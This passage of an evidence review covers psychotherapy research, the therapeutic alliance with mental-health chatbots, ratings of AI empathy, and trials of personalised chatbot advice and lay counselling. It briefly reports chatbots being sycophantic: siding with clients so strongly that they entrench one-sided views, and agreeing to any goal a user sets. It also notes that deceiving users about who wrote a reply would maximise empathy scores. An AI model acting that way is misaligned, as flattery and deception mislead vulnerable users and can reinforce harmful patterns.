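Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses that compared therapies directly. The table gives five of their results. A positive difference favours the treatment named first.

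| Problem | Treatments compared | Comparisons | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | CBT and other therapies | 41 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) |
| Depression | CBT and supportive therapy | 16 | 0.10 (−0.06 to 0.25) |
| Eating disorders | CBT and other therapies | 11 | 0.31 (0.16 to 0.46) |
| Post-traumatic stress | CBT and EMDR | 11 | −0.43 (−0.86 to −0.01) |
| Psychotic disorders | Befriending and other therapies | 11 | −0.37 (−0.60 to −0.13) |

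In EMDR, clients recall a trauma while making guided eye movements. Befriending is friendly conversation without a technique. For depression, the Dodo bird verdict that all therapies work about equally well seems roughly right. For other problems, results do differ between therapies, which supporters of common factors attribute to unfair comparisons. Some of the treatments that did worse were never meant to work, and researchers tend to find in favour of the therapy they believe in. Across 29 meta-analyses, this allegiance had a correlation of .26 with the results. But EMDR and CBT are both full treatments, so a weak comparison treatment can't explain the gap between them, though the confidence interval for that gap almost reaches zero.

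Those who think techniques matter also point out that most trials are too small to find a difference between therapies. A trial needs 548 people to detect a difference of 0.24, roughly the smallest that would matter to patients with depression. The 46 trials comparing CBT for depression with another therapy averaged 52 people, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 or more. Even equal results wouldn't show that techniques don't matter, since therapies that break different links in a loop could work equally well.

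Researchers can test a technique more directly by removing it from a treatment. In 16 such studies of depression, the full treatment beat the reduced one by an effect size of 0.21. Three studies also found that treatment focused on thoughts worked better when behavioural activation was added. This is some evidence for specific techniques, but only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias, and an earlier analysis of 27 studies across disorders found no difference.

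Cuijpers and colleagues explain that no data support the percentages in a 1992 pie chart in which common factors account for 30% of improvement and techniques for 15%. They say the figures were one psychologist's impressions of the literature.

### A trial that both sides could claim

In *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Çınaroğlu, Yılmazer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 60 adults in Istanbul with generalised anxiety to three groups of 20. One group had 12 weekly online sessions of CBT, which included relaxation, homework and work on thoughts. Another had 12 sessions of psychoanalytic therapy, which explored unconscious conflicts and patterns in relationships, including the one with the therapist. The third group was on a waiting list for treatment.

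| | CBT | Psychoanalytic therapy | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety before (0 to 63) | 28.4 | 27.9 | 27.6 |
| Anxiety after | 12.1 | 13.4 | 25.9 |
| Alliance at the end (1 to 7) | 5.87 | 5.92 | not measured |

CBT and psychoanalytic therapy used different techniques but had equally good relationships and nearly equal results, which is consistent with the contextual model. The difference of 1.3 points is an effect size of 0.21 in favour of CBT, but the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.86, so the data fit a large advantage for CBT, a moderate one for psychoanalytic therapy, or none. Çınaroğlu and colleagues say that the trial can't show the two are equivalent.

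The four authors were also the therapists, two for each treatment, so a difference between the treatments could reflect a difference between the two pairs of therapists. Their hopes may also have affected the results. Both therapies beat the waitlist by about 2 standard deviations, more than twice the average that Harrer and colleagues found for generalised anxiety. Clients rated the alliance only at the end, so those who felt better may have rated it more generously.

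### The alliance scores of chatbots

People have confided in programs since ELIZA in the 1960s, and researchers now give chatbot users a short form of the alliance questionnaire. The average scores below are out of 5.

| Partner | Average alliance score |
|---|---|
| Pat, a chatbot for parents | 4.10 |
| Wysa, a mental health chatbot | 3.64 or 3.75 |
| Therabot, an LLM chatbot built for therapy | about 3.6 |
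| Woebot, a chatbot that teaches CBT skills | 3.36 |
| Human therapists, in one comparison study | about 3.8 |

The figures for Pat, Woebot and the human therapists come from *Engagement, Satisfaction, and Therapeutic Alliance With an AI Conversational Agent for Parents*, which reports 3.75 for Wysa. *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance* reports 3.64 for Wysa, from 1,205 users. Therabot's score comes from *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review that found most trials of such chatbots didn't measure the alliance directly.

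The chatbots scored almost as high as therapists, and Pat scored higher, but the scores come from separate groups of people with different problems, and users who disliked a chatbot may have left before they were asked to rate it. A total score can also hide a weakness. Woebot's users rated the bond alone at 3.8, so if the total and bond scores come from the same people, they must have rated agreement on goals and tasks lower, at about 3.1. Those are the parts that predicted outcome in the studies of CBT.

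### Whether people find AI replies empathic

In blind comparisons, people usually prefer AI responses to human ones. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a study in which health professionals compared answers from AI and doctors to medical questions from an online forum, without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 78.6% of 585 cases and rated the AI's answers as more empathic. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, AI replies were rated more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders.

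People rate a reply lower when they learn that a machine wrote it. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* describes a study in which some participants were told the truth about who had written a reply and others were misled. Chatbot replies scored higher than doctors' replies under either label, and any reply scored higher when people thought a doctor had written it. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that participants attributed to a doctor, so a developer could get the best scores only by deceiving people. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* cites an experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when the labels were honest.

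Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died, and then to pick a reply from one of two decks, accurately labeled "human" and "AI". In the first three studies, participants chose the human deck 57 to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies higher. The same pattern held in the fourth study, which used events from participants' own lives.

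The size of the AI's lead depended on the human replies it was compared with. It led by more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale against replies by undergraduate research assistants, but by only about 0.2 against human replies that researchers had selected for quality or that trained responders had written. These experiments mostly test single replies, and writing one warm paragraph is much easier than keeping someone's trust for ten weeks while asking them to do things they dread.

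### People who resist help

A therapist finds out how good an alliance is when the client resists. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients with Chinese-language chatbots. The counsellors complained that the chatbots offered a little sympathy and then advice before finding out much about the problem. The chatbots also repeated stock phrases, took metaphors literally, and sided with the client so strongly that they could entrench a one-sided view.

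The researchers then used an LLM to simulate this kind of resistant client, who gave short answers, revealed little and rejected suggestions. They ran the simulation with 17 systems on 50 cases, and a second LLM scored the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4, the best system overall, had scored about 4.9 with a cooperative client both for keeping the client engaged and for improving the client's mood. With the resistant client, it scored 1.8 for engagement and 1.5 for mood. Most of the specialised emotional support models scored close to 1 on both.

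Part of this drop is built into the test. At each turn, the simulator had a 30% chance of worsening the client's mood whatever the chatbot wrote, and no human counsellor faced the same simulated client for comparison. The ranking of the systems is more useful to a developer. In one conversation, when the client rejected a question from GPT-5.4, it gave her the concrete help she wanted. When she later said that its suggestions for persuading her mother would fail, it stopped adding more and proposed setting boundaries. EmoLLM, a specialised model, kept recommending patience and communication after the client had called such advice impractical.

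Training on difficult conversations helps somewhat. A small model trained on 1,000 cooperative and 1,000 resistant dialogues improved its score for changing its approach from 1.3 to 2.6, but its engagement score reached only 1.7. A developer who tests a chatbot only with cooperative users will miss most of these problems.

### What the score means when the partner is a program

Researchers reword the questionnaire to use it with software. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, users rated whether "the chatbot and I were working towards mutually agreed upon goals". The statement about feeling appreciated is harder to adapt, because a chatbot may be unable to appreciate anyone. Wenger and colleagues believe that AI has no emotional experience to share. If they are right, a chatbot could meet Rogers's last condition, that the client perceives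 acceptance and understanding, without meeting the three that concern the therapist. Others reply that only the effect on the recipient matters, in which case the questionnaire score has to predict that effect.

Agreement on goals also means less when the helper would agree to anything. A therapist who thinks a goal will keep the loop going can object, and the two can take that objection into account when they settle on a goal. If the woman who lost her job tells a sycophantic chatbot that she wants to feel comfortable staying at home, it may simply help her do so, and she could truthfully give it full marks for shared goals. With a human therapist, researchers can ask both people to rate the alliance. Wolf and colleagues found that clients' and therapists' ratings of the same alliance correlated at only .16, so a client's rating is a partial view, but it is the only one available for a chatbot.

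High alliance scores may partly reflect need or habit. Users of Clare, another mental health chatbot, reported a strong bond within three to five days, especially if they were lonely. Those with more symptoms also reported stronger alliances. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, more frequent users rated the alliance higher (a correlation of .26), which could equally reflect a helpful relationship or a growing attachment.

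A developer can test whether the alliance score is useful by measuring it in the first two weeks and measuring symptoms several weeks later. If the score predicts improvement after accounting for earlier improvement and how often people used the chatbot, it carries some of the information it does in human therapy; otherwise, it measures how much people like the product.

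## Deciding how much to learn about the person

People can feel understood by a program that knows nothing about them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), found this in the 1960s with ELIZA, which many people consider the first chatbot. But a helper may need more information to help someone get better than to make them feel understood. Trials suggest that detailed knowledge of a person improves treatment only slightly. A few facts matter much more, because standard advice can be dangerous if the helper doesn't know them.

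### ELIZA

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains how the program formed its replies. It scanned the user's sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried the patterns attached to it until one fitted. The pattern cut the sentence into pieces, and a second rule put some of them into a stock phrase. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a pattern with "you" followed later by "me". ELIZA dropped "It seems that", kept "hate", and typed "What makes you think I hate you". In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", so ELIZA could type a question about who in particular the user was thinking of. If it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

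The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried with ELIZA contained about 50 keywords. The program discarded almost everything people typed, so it couldn't build a picture of anyone. Weizenbaum's published script has four replies for many sentences starting with "I am". If someone typed "I am in danger at home", ELIZA could have replied "How long have you been in danger at home" or, a few turns later, "Do you enjoy being in danger at home".

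Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers because such a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), Shrager argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people and machines converse, and didn't set out to build a chatbot. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum wrote that he did not intend to pursue therapeutic uses.

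Some people were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew it was a program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976, he concluded that short exposure to such a program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

The evidence for that is thin. Weizenbaum told first-time users to pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when users stopped pretending. Berry and Ciston found different versions of his most famous sample conversation and signs that it had been edited before publication. The secretary may only have wanted to keep her boss from reading over her shoulder. None of these accounts measures whether anyone felt better a week later.

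ELIZA shows that a user's sense of being understood is a poor test of how much a chatbot has understood. Weizenbaum's harder test was whether the listener could draw valid conclusions from what it heard. He also wanted later programs to reveal their misunderstandings instead of hiding them. When a user asked one of his 1967 programs for the area of a ball, it checked whether to treat the ball as a circle or a sphere before calculating. A support chatbot could do the same with the woman who stopped seeing her friends by writing, "I'm assuming you stay in because you're worried about what they'll think. Is that right?"

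### Trials of tailored treatment

Schulte (1996) points out in *Tailor-Made and Standardized Therapy* that doctors mainly choose treatments by diagnosis, while behaviour therapists have typically assumed that they must analyse each person's problem and design a treatment to fit. Schulte, Künzel and colleagues (1992) had tested that assumption with 120 people in *Tailor-made versus standardized therapy of phobic patients*. One group had a standard course of exposure, each person in the second group had a treatment designed for them, and each person in the third had a treatment designed for somebody else. The standard course did best, and people who got their own plan did not clearly do better than those who got somebody else's.

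One likely reason is that exposure works well for phobias, and therapists who design their own treatments can use less of it. The result may not carry over to problems for which no single technique is clearly better than the others.

Pooled results from later trials slightly favour tailoring. Across nine trials with 5,134 participants, personalised therapy had an advantage, with an effect size of about 0.2. Seven studies of adolescents gave an effect size of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.39. On the PHQ-9, an effect of 0.21 would be about one point. The trials personalised treatment in very different ways, so the average can't be used to tell which way is worth copying.

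In online CBT, tailoring often means combining modules from several programmes to suit the person's mix of problems. *What therapists do during guidance in individually tailored internet-based cognitive behavioral therapy* concludes that this works, though not necessarily better than a fixed programme. *Comparing individually tailored to disorder-specific internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy* found that a tailored programme was not meaningfully worse for depression than one designed for depression alone. For panic, its effect was 0.36 smaller than a dedicated panic programme's, but few participants had panic and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Still, if a tool identifies panic as the main problem, its developer has some reason to offer the whole panic programme rather than a selection of modules.

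Another approach is to keep the treatments standard and use a statistical model to decide who gets which. *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 951 patients in the English health service. The model used information from the first assessment to predict who would need more help. Those patients went straight to full therapy, and the rest began with guided self-help, which is written or online treatment with brief support from a helper. In the comparison group, clinicians usually started people with guided self-help and moved them on if it failed. Depression improved reliably in 52.3% of the patients the model sorted and in 45.1% of the others. More of the sorted patients had full therapy, which made their treatment cost more, so some of the gain may come from extra treatment rather than better matching.

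More detailed models don't automatically do better. Nye (2022) examined symptom networks, which are statistical maps of how symptoms are linked, and concluded that they are not sufficient for matching people with depression to treatments. The same limit may apply to any tool that chooses a treatment using only a diagram of the user's feedback loop.

### Help in a single session

Single-session interventions rely least on information about the person. They are short programmes, often online, that should do some good even if the person never comes back. In *Little Treatments, Promising Effects?*, Schleider and Weisz (2017) pooled 50 trials with young people and found an average effect size of 0.32.

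The American psychologist Jessica Schleider and her colleagues then ran a much larger trial, reported in *A randomized trial of online single-session interventions for adolescent depression during COVID-19* (2022). They recruited 2,452 Americans aged 13 to 16 with raised depression scores, mostly through social media, and randomly assigned each to one of three online programmes. One taught behavioural activation, another taught that people's traits can change, and the control programme encouraged participants to share their feelings. Three months later, the first two had each reduced depression slightly more than the control (d = 0.18). They also reduced hopelessness and restrictive eating.

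An effect of 0.18 is small, about a quarter of the average for a full course of therapy. But it was measured against another supportive programme rather than a waitlist, and a free programme that takes less than an hour can reach teenagers who would otherwise get no help.

The behavioural activation programme gave everyone the same explanation and let them write their own plans. A girl who has stopped going to football practice can fill in "football" herself. The plan can fit her life even if the software has no record of why she stopped and can't interpret the word. A rule-based chatbot can work the same way.

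### A trial of personal information in chatbot advice

An LLM can use far more personal detail than a fixed programme can. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) tested whether using that detail helps. The researchers, most of whom worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly represented the UK population. Each talked to GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM, for 20 minutes.

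Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups. Eight groups discussed their chosen problem, with versions of the chatbot that differed in three ways:

- whether its instructions stressed safety
- whether they asked for specific or general advice
- whether it could see personal information, namely demographic details, questionnaire scores and the answers about the problem

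The ninth group talked about a hobby or interest.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, or about one extra person in 24. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Neither of the other two instructions reliably changed how many people followed the advice.

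The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. At follow-up, people whose chatbot had seen their information scored 0.05 higher than those whose chatbot had not (interval 0.01 to 0.08). Such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1, so this is a very small gain. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse, by 0.09, than those who had talked about a hobby. By follow-up the gap was 0.02, which could easily have been chance, and for people whose chatbot had seen their information it was almost exactly zero.

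People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was just as true of people who followed advice about a hobby. Those who followed either kind of advice may have been readier to make changes, whatever the chatbot suggested.

Serious harm was rare. A separate program checked every reply and replaced the ones it judged harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. About 6 to 8% of each group got noticeably more depressed or anxious by follow-up, with no clear difference between those who discussed problems and those who discussed hobbies. But people didn't seem to become more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

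Every participant could tell GPT-4o about their problem during the 20 minutes, so the trial measures only what a file of background details adds. It doesn't show that a chatbot can do without information. The trial also had no comparison group without a conversation, so both kinds of chat may have helped a little or not at all. Luettgau and colleagues studied one conversation per person in a general sample, and someone with severe depression might benefit more or be harmed more.

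Personal information changed people's behaviour more clearly than it changed their well-being, which is awkward for developers. Personalisation that leads four more people in a hundred to follow a tool's advice is useful if the advice is good, but makes the tool slightly worse if the advice reinforces a harmful loop.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

One conversation may be too short for personal knowledge to matter. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The results cover the 992 who finished.

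In the memory group, the chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it received a description of the person that another LLM had written from a questionnaire about their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. The questionnaire typically took 26 minutes to fill in. The control group's chatbot started afresh each day.

The table gives the changes in standard deviations.

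| Outcome | Change per session with repeated use | Memory compared with control | Survey compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the chatbot | +0.19 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Finding it competent | +0.15 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Finding it useful | +0.12 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Personal details in messages | +0.13 | rose faster, by 0.08 per session | no clear difference |
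| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | began 0.35 lower | began 0.41 lower, then rose faster |

People grew closer to the chatbot whether or not it remembered them. A developer who adds a memory feature and sees attachment rise over the first week could easily credit the feature for a rise that would have happened anyway. The cause of the rise is harder to identify because every group used a chatbot, but some of it may come from people getting used to the daily task.

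The memory group was less willing to take advice on the first day, which is odd because its chatbot had nothing to remember yet. The chatbot's instructions on how to personalise may have been enough to put people off, so it is hard to attribute their reaction to how much information it had about them.

Personalisation also affected how comfortable people felt asking other people for advice. After five days, the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts. The survey group didn't show the same fall for friends and experts, and was 0.29 standard deviations more comfortable than the control group with asking an expert. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people see a chatbot as more like a machine when it works from a questionnaire, and more like a friend when it recalls yesterday's conversation. They didn't test this explanation, but they describe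 an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues that fits it. In that trial, memory made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend but didn't improve their emotional or social health.

The study didn't measure symptoms, so it can't show whether either group's relationships or mood improved. Combined with the earlier results, it gives little reason to collect a long life history before offering help.

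### What a helper still has to find out

Learning certain facts can matter enormously for a few people, even when the average benefit is small. A helper needs to cover at least the following before giving standard advice. The questions are examples and may need rewording for some people.

| What to find out | A way to ask | What the answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Are you safe right now? Have you thought about ending your life?" | Someone at risk needs a person and a proper assessment before any technique. |
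| Medical causes | "Is this new? Have you seen a doctor, or changed any medicine, alcohol or drugs?" | An overactive thyroid can cause a racing heart, and therapy won't treat it. |
| Abuse | "Does anyone hurt you, frighten you or control where you go?" | Testing a realistic fear could get them hurt. |
| Psychosis or mania | "Have you had days of hardly sleeping but being full of energy? Do you hear or see things that others don't?" | Some standard techniques can make these conditions worse. |
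| What they have tried | "What have you already done about this, and what happened?" | Repeating advice that failed wastes effort and may add to hopelessness. |
| What they want | "If this went well, what would be different in a month?" | The plan needs a goal that the person cares about. |

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he lies awake for hours. He spends nine hours in bed, sleeps for about six, and worries for the rest, so he now associates his bed with worry. A standard treatment for insomnia limits time in bed to roughly the hours a person sleeps, so the chatbot tells him to go to bed at 1 a.m. and get up at 7, however he slept. This is sound advice for most people with insomnia because it makes them sleepier at bedtime and breaks the link between bed and worry.

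But two years ago, this man went four nights with almost no sleep, felt wonderful, spent his savings and ended up in hospital. He has bipolar disorder, and losing sleep can set off another manic episode. He didn't mention this because he thought he was only asking about sleep. Even with many details about his job, childhood and hobbies, a chatbot would still give him dangerous advice if it had no information about his bipolar disorder. The question about mania in the table would probably have led him to mention it, and the chatbot could then have left out the sleep limit and told him to speak to his psychiatrist.

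A simple rule for choosing questions is to ask when

p × b > c

Here p is the chance that the answer changes the advice, b is how much better the new advice is for that person, and c is the burden of asking, including effort, embarrassment and the risk of a leak. Imagine 10,000 users with insomnia, of whom 2% have had a manic episode. If limiting sleep sets off a new episode in one in ten of those 200 people, recommending it to everyone without asking about past mania causes 20 episodes. These numbers are invented, but they show why a question can be worth asking even when 98% of the answers change nothing. A question about the man's favourite music has a p of almost zero unless the plan involves music.

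The rule is also a reason not to ask everything at once. A frightened person may give up halfway through a 26-minute questionnaire. The helper needs to ask about danger early, but can leave the question about mania until just before suggesting a sleep limit. Some of the most useful information doesn't exist at the start. For example, a helper can find out whether pleasant activities lift someone's mood only by having them try some and asking what happened.

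### Privacy

The facts that matter most for safety are often the ones that would do the most damage if they leaked. A record of psychosis could embarrass someone at work, and a record of abuse could put a woman in danger if her partner reads it on her phone. Before asking about violence, a chatbot should therefore ask whether anyone else can read the conversation.

Users may not notice how much they give away. In the DeepMind trial, people in the memory group came to include more personal details in their messages, but they didn't describe their conversations as deeper or more intimate than others did. People in all three groups also became more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI, and their views on this shifted more than their views on seeking advice, care or friendship from it. Consent on the first day is therefore a weak guide to what someone would agree to on the fifth.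 Akbulut and colleagues recommend making it easy for people to see and remove what they have shared.

Deleting everything after each conversation also causes problems. A person would have to describe the abuse again each time, and a chatbot that forgot about the mania could suggest the sleep limit next week. One compromise is to store what follows from a fact and delete the fact itself. The instruction "Do not suggest limiting sleep" protects the man with bipolar disorder almost as well as his psychiatric history would, and reveals much less to anyone who finds it. The chatbot can also keep his current plan and what happened when he tried it, since its next advice depends on both. Background details added little in these trials, so there is little reason to keep the rest.

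## Deciding how much training and human contact the help needs

A helper who needs only a few facts about a person may also need less training than a therapist. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s by replacing therapists with college professors, community health workers, books and websites. For depression, briefly trained people get good results when they follow a defined treatment under supervision. Written courses help even without human contact, but the benefit is usually smaller and many people give up.

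### Professionals and amateurs

In 1979 the psychologists Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley compared professional therapists with college professors, each seeing clients for a limited time. They expected the therapists' technical skills to give them an advantage, but on average the therapists' clients did no better than the professors'.

In the same year Joseph Durlak reviewed more than 40 comparisons of professionals with paraprofessionals, meaning helpers such as students and volunteers without graduate training in therapy. He concluded that the paraprofessionals did at least as well. Critics rejected nearly all of his studies as badly designed or inconclusive (Stein and Lambert, 1984, *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome*). Another team claimed that paraprofessionals did better, but Berman and Norton (1985), in *Does Professional Training Make a Therapist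 More Effective?*, left out the problematic studies and found the two about equal, with professionals slightly ahead in brief treatments and with older patients. A decade later, *Another dodo bird verdict?* (1995) examined the critics' main objections and found no sign that the flaws had biased the results against professionals.

This equality covers a fairly narrow range of problems. In the studies that Stein and Lambert examined, most clients had moderately severe problems and had sought help themselves. Almost half of the studies let therapists use any treatment they liked or described the treatment only vaguely, so the comparisons provide little evidence about a professional using the best technique for a specific problem. Experience may also help a little. *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience* cites a later review that found a modest link between experience and both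 fewer dropouts and better outcomes.

A recent trial called SUMMIT made a much cleaner comparison, because all the providers delivered the same short course of behavioural activation. *Engagement, efficacy, and experiences of psychotherapy for perinatal populations* reports that it enrolled 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers in Toronto, North Carolina and the Chicago area. Some saw specialists with at least five years' experience of therapy, while others saw nurses or midwives with no formal training in mental health care. *Bridges to treatment satisfaction* reports that the nurses and midwives were non-inferior to the specialists for both depression and anxiety three months after the women joined, meaning that any shortfall was smaller than a limit the researchers had set in advance. But *Scaling Up Maternal Mental healthcare by Increasing access to Treatment (SUMMIT)* explains that an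 expert supervised the nurses and midwives throughout, so the trial doesn't show what they could do without supervision.

Results for trauma are less reassuring. In *The effectiveness of psychological interventions for reducing PTSD and psychological distress*, a meta-analysis of studies of first responders, programmes run by clinicians reduced post-traumatic stress more than those run by others, but their effects on depression did not clearly differ. The clinicians and non-clinicians worked in different studies, though, so their programmes may have differed in other ways.

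Comparisons between specialists and non-specialists can be badly misleading. *Mental health interventions for adolescents with depression and anxiety*, a review of studies in poorer countries, gives a median effect on depression of 1.01 for specialists and 0.26 for non-specialists. But the specialists' results ranged from 0.04 to 2.88, and only one of their five studies had a large enough sample. The reviewers had very low certainty in the specialists' figure and high certainty in the non-specialists'.

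### The Friendship Bench

In Harare, Zimbabwe, lay counsellors see people on benches outside public clinics. A lay counsellor has no professional qualification but has trained to deliver one defined form of support. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the pilot, in which ten women trained for eight days to screen for distress and deliver the therapy, and then worked under supervision.

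They used problem-solving therapy, which *The effectiveness of depression management for improving HIV care outcomes in Malawi* divides into finding a solution, carrying it out and checking the result. Suppose a man can't sleep because he owes two months' rent. The counsellor helps him pick this problem from several, and he decides to offer his landlord small weekly payments. At the next session they discuss the landlord's answer and, if he refused, try something else. In the toy model, this lowers both the stress that each day adds (s) and the share of distress that carries over (g). That suits a programme that began after many people in the area had lost their homes and livelihoods to state violence.

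For the main trial, Chibanda, Bowers and colleagues (2015), in *The Friendship Bench programme*, planned to randomise 24 clinics, chosen by chance from 42, rather than individual patients. Randomising whole clinics reduces the risk that patients in the comparison group pick up parts of the treatment. *Lay-delivered talk therapies for adults affected by humanitarian crises* reports that, after six months, people offered the Friendship Bench scored 4.9 points lower on a local symptom questionnaire than people who had enhanced usual care. This is a big difference, given that the questionnaire has 14 questions and people needed a score of at least 9 to join. Depression and anxiety were also lower in the Friendship Bench group, and people with suicidal thoughts benefited about as much as others.

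The programme hasn't worked equally well in every trial. *A guide to selecting psychological interventions* lists a later Zimbabwean trial with people living with HIV, which found no benefit for depression or distress at 12 months, although 88% of participants attended all six sessions.

### The Healthy Activity Program

The Healthy Activity Program in Goa, India, trained its counsellors for much longer. They attended a three-week workshop, which also covered a separate treatment for harmful drinking, and then saw patients as trainees for six months (Patel, Weobong and colleagues, 2017, *The Healthy Activity Program (HAP), a lay counsellor-delivered brief psychological treatment*). Eleven trainees who passed competence tests, including role plays, took part in the trial.

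The treatment is behavioural activation, shortened from the usual 20 to 24 sessions to between six and eight, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. A typical patient was a married woman in her early forties who had only primary schooling and no job outside the home. In the first sessions, the counsellor might explain how doing less can deepen low mood, using pictures for those who can't read, and ask her to keep track of what she does and how she feels. If she has stopped visiting her sister, they plan a visit for a particular day, discuss what might prevent it, and review it the following week. Counsellors could also advise on sleep, rumination or difficult conversations. More than nine in ten of the later sessions took place in patients' homes.

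The counsellors met weekly in groups of four to six and rated randomly chosen recordings of each other's sessions. They also had individual supervision twice a month. An international expert had trained five local specialists, who trained and supervised the counsellors. The counsellors' ratings nearly matched those of the expert supervisors, so colleagues with a good checklist could do much of the routine quality control.

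The researchers screened 31,888 people at ten public health centres and enrolled 495 with PHQ-9 scores of 15 or more. Half, chosen at random, got enhanced usual care, in which the doctor received the screening result and guidelines for treating depression. The other half got the same care plus the counselling. After three months, 64% of those offered counselling and 39% of the others scored below 10, a range that still includes mild symptoms. People offered counselling were 2.3 times as likely to score below 5.

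The effect size on a second depression questionnaire was 0.48, close to the average for therapy in trials with a low risk of bias. The benefit was about 12 points for people who started with severe depression and 6 points for the rest. This is weak but useful evidence against reserving lay counsellors for mild cases.

*Sustained effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Healthy Activity Programme* reports that the counselled group had kept its gains a year after joining. Its lead over the other group had shrunk from 7.6 to 4.5 points because the other group had improved.

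Neither programme's main trial compared lay counsellors with professionals. Few people in the Goa trial took antidepressants, and probably few had ever had psychological treatment, so the realistic alternative to seeing a lay counsellor was getting very little help. The counselling also did not suit everyone, and almost a third of patients left before the planned end, typically after one session.

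### Self-help books and online courses

A self-help book gives readers the explanations, diaries and exercises that a CBT therapist would go through in person. An online course usually splits the same material into weekly modules and adds questionnaires and a place to submit homework. In guided versions, a helper reads the homework and writes back, which takes about 20 minutes per person per week according to *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). The paper cites a meta-analysis in which guided online CBT worked about as well as in-person therapy.

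Unguided online courses have a small average effect on depression. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* describes a meta-analysis that pooled individual data from 3,876 people in 13 trials, in which unguided courses beat the control conditions by an effect size of 0.27. *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports effect sizes of 0.31 for depression, or 0.22 after corrections for weak and unpublished trials, and 0.45 for anxiety.

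A similar analysis of guided courses, with 4,889 people in 24 trials, found that the odds of responding were 2.5 times those in control groups. If 19% of people would have responded anyway, as in the control groups Cuijpers and colleagues studied, guided courses would raise that to about 37%. The trials of guided and unguided courses differ in other ways, so direct comparisons are better evidence of what the guide adds. *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People* cites a review of 39 trials in which guided courses did better than unguided ones at the end of treatment, but no better after 6 or 12 months.

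Guidance makes a much bigger difference to whether people finish. An older review cited in *Behind the Scenes of Online Therapeutic Feedback in Blended Therapy for Depression* found that 72% of people completed courses with a therapist's support, 65% with support from administrative staff who helped them through the course but gave no therapy, and 26% with no support. These figures also come from different trials, but they suggest that having somebody check on progress matters more for completion than that person's clinical skill.

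Severe symptoms alone aren't a reason to refuse someone a guided course. In the analysis of guided courses, people who started with more severe depression were slightly more likely to reach remission. This may be partly because the researchers measured how far scores had changed, and people who start with higher scores have more room to improve. Cuijpers and colleagues also found larger effects in therapy trials whose participants were more depressed at the start.

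### What a guide adds

A guide provides accountability, because people have a reason to fill in their diary when they know someone will read it. The guide doesn't need a rigid timetable, though. Käll, Olsson Lynch and colleagues (2023), in *Scheduled Support Versus Support on Demand in Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found only small differences between scheduled support and support that people had to ask for.

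Guides can also notice and correct mistakes, which a book can't. Suppose a man who fears public speaking reports that he gave a talk and it went fine. When the guide asks for details, he says he read every word from his notes and never looked up. This is a safety behaviour, and he may conclude that the notes saved him. The guide can suggest that he give the next talk with only a few headings. If exposure makes him more anxious in the second week, the guide can reassure him that this is common and usually passes.

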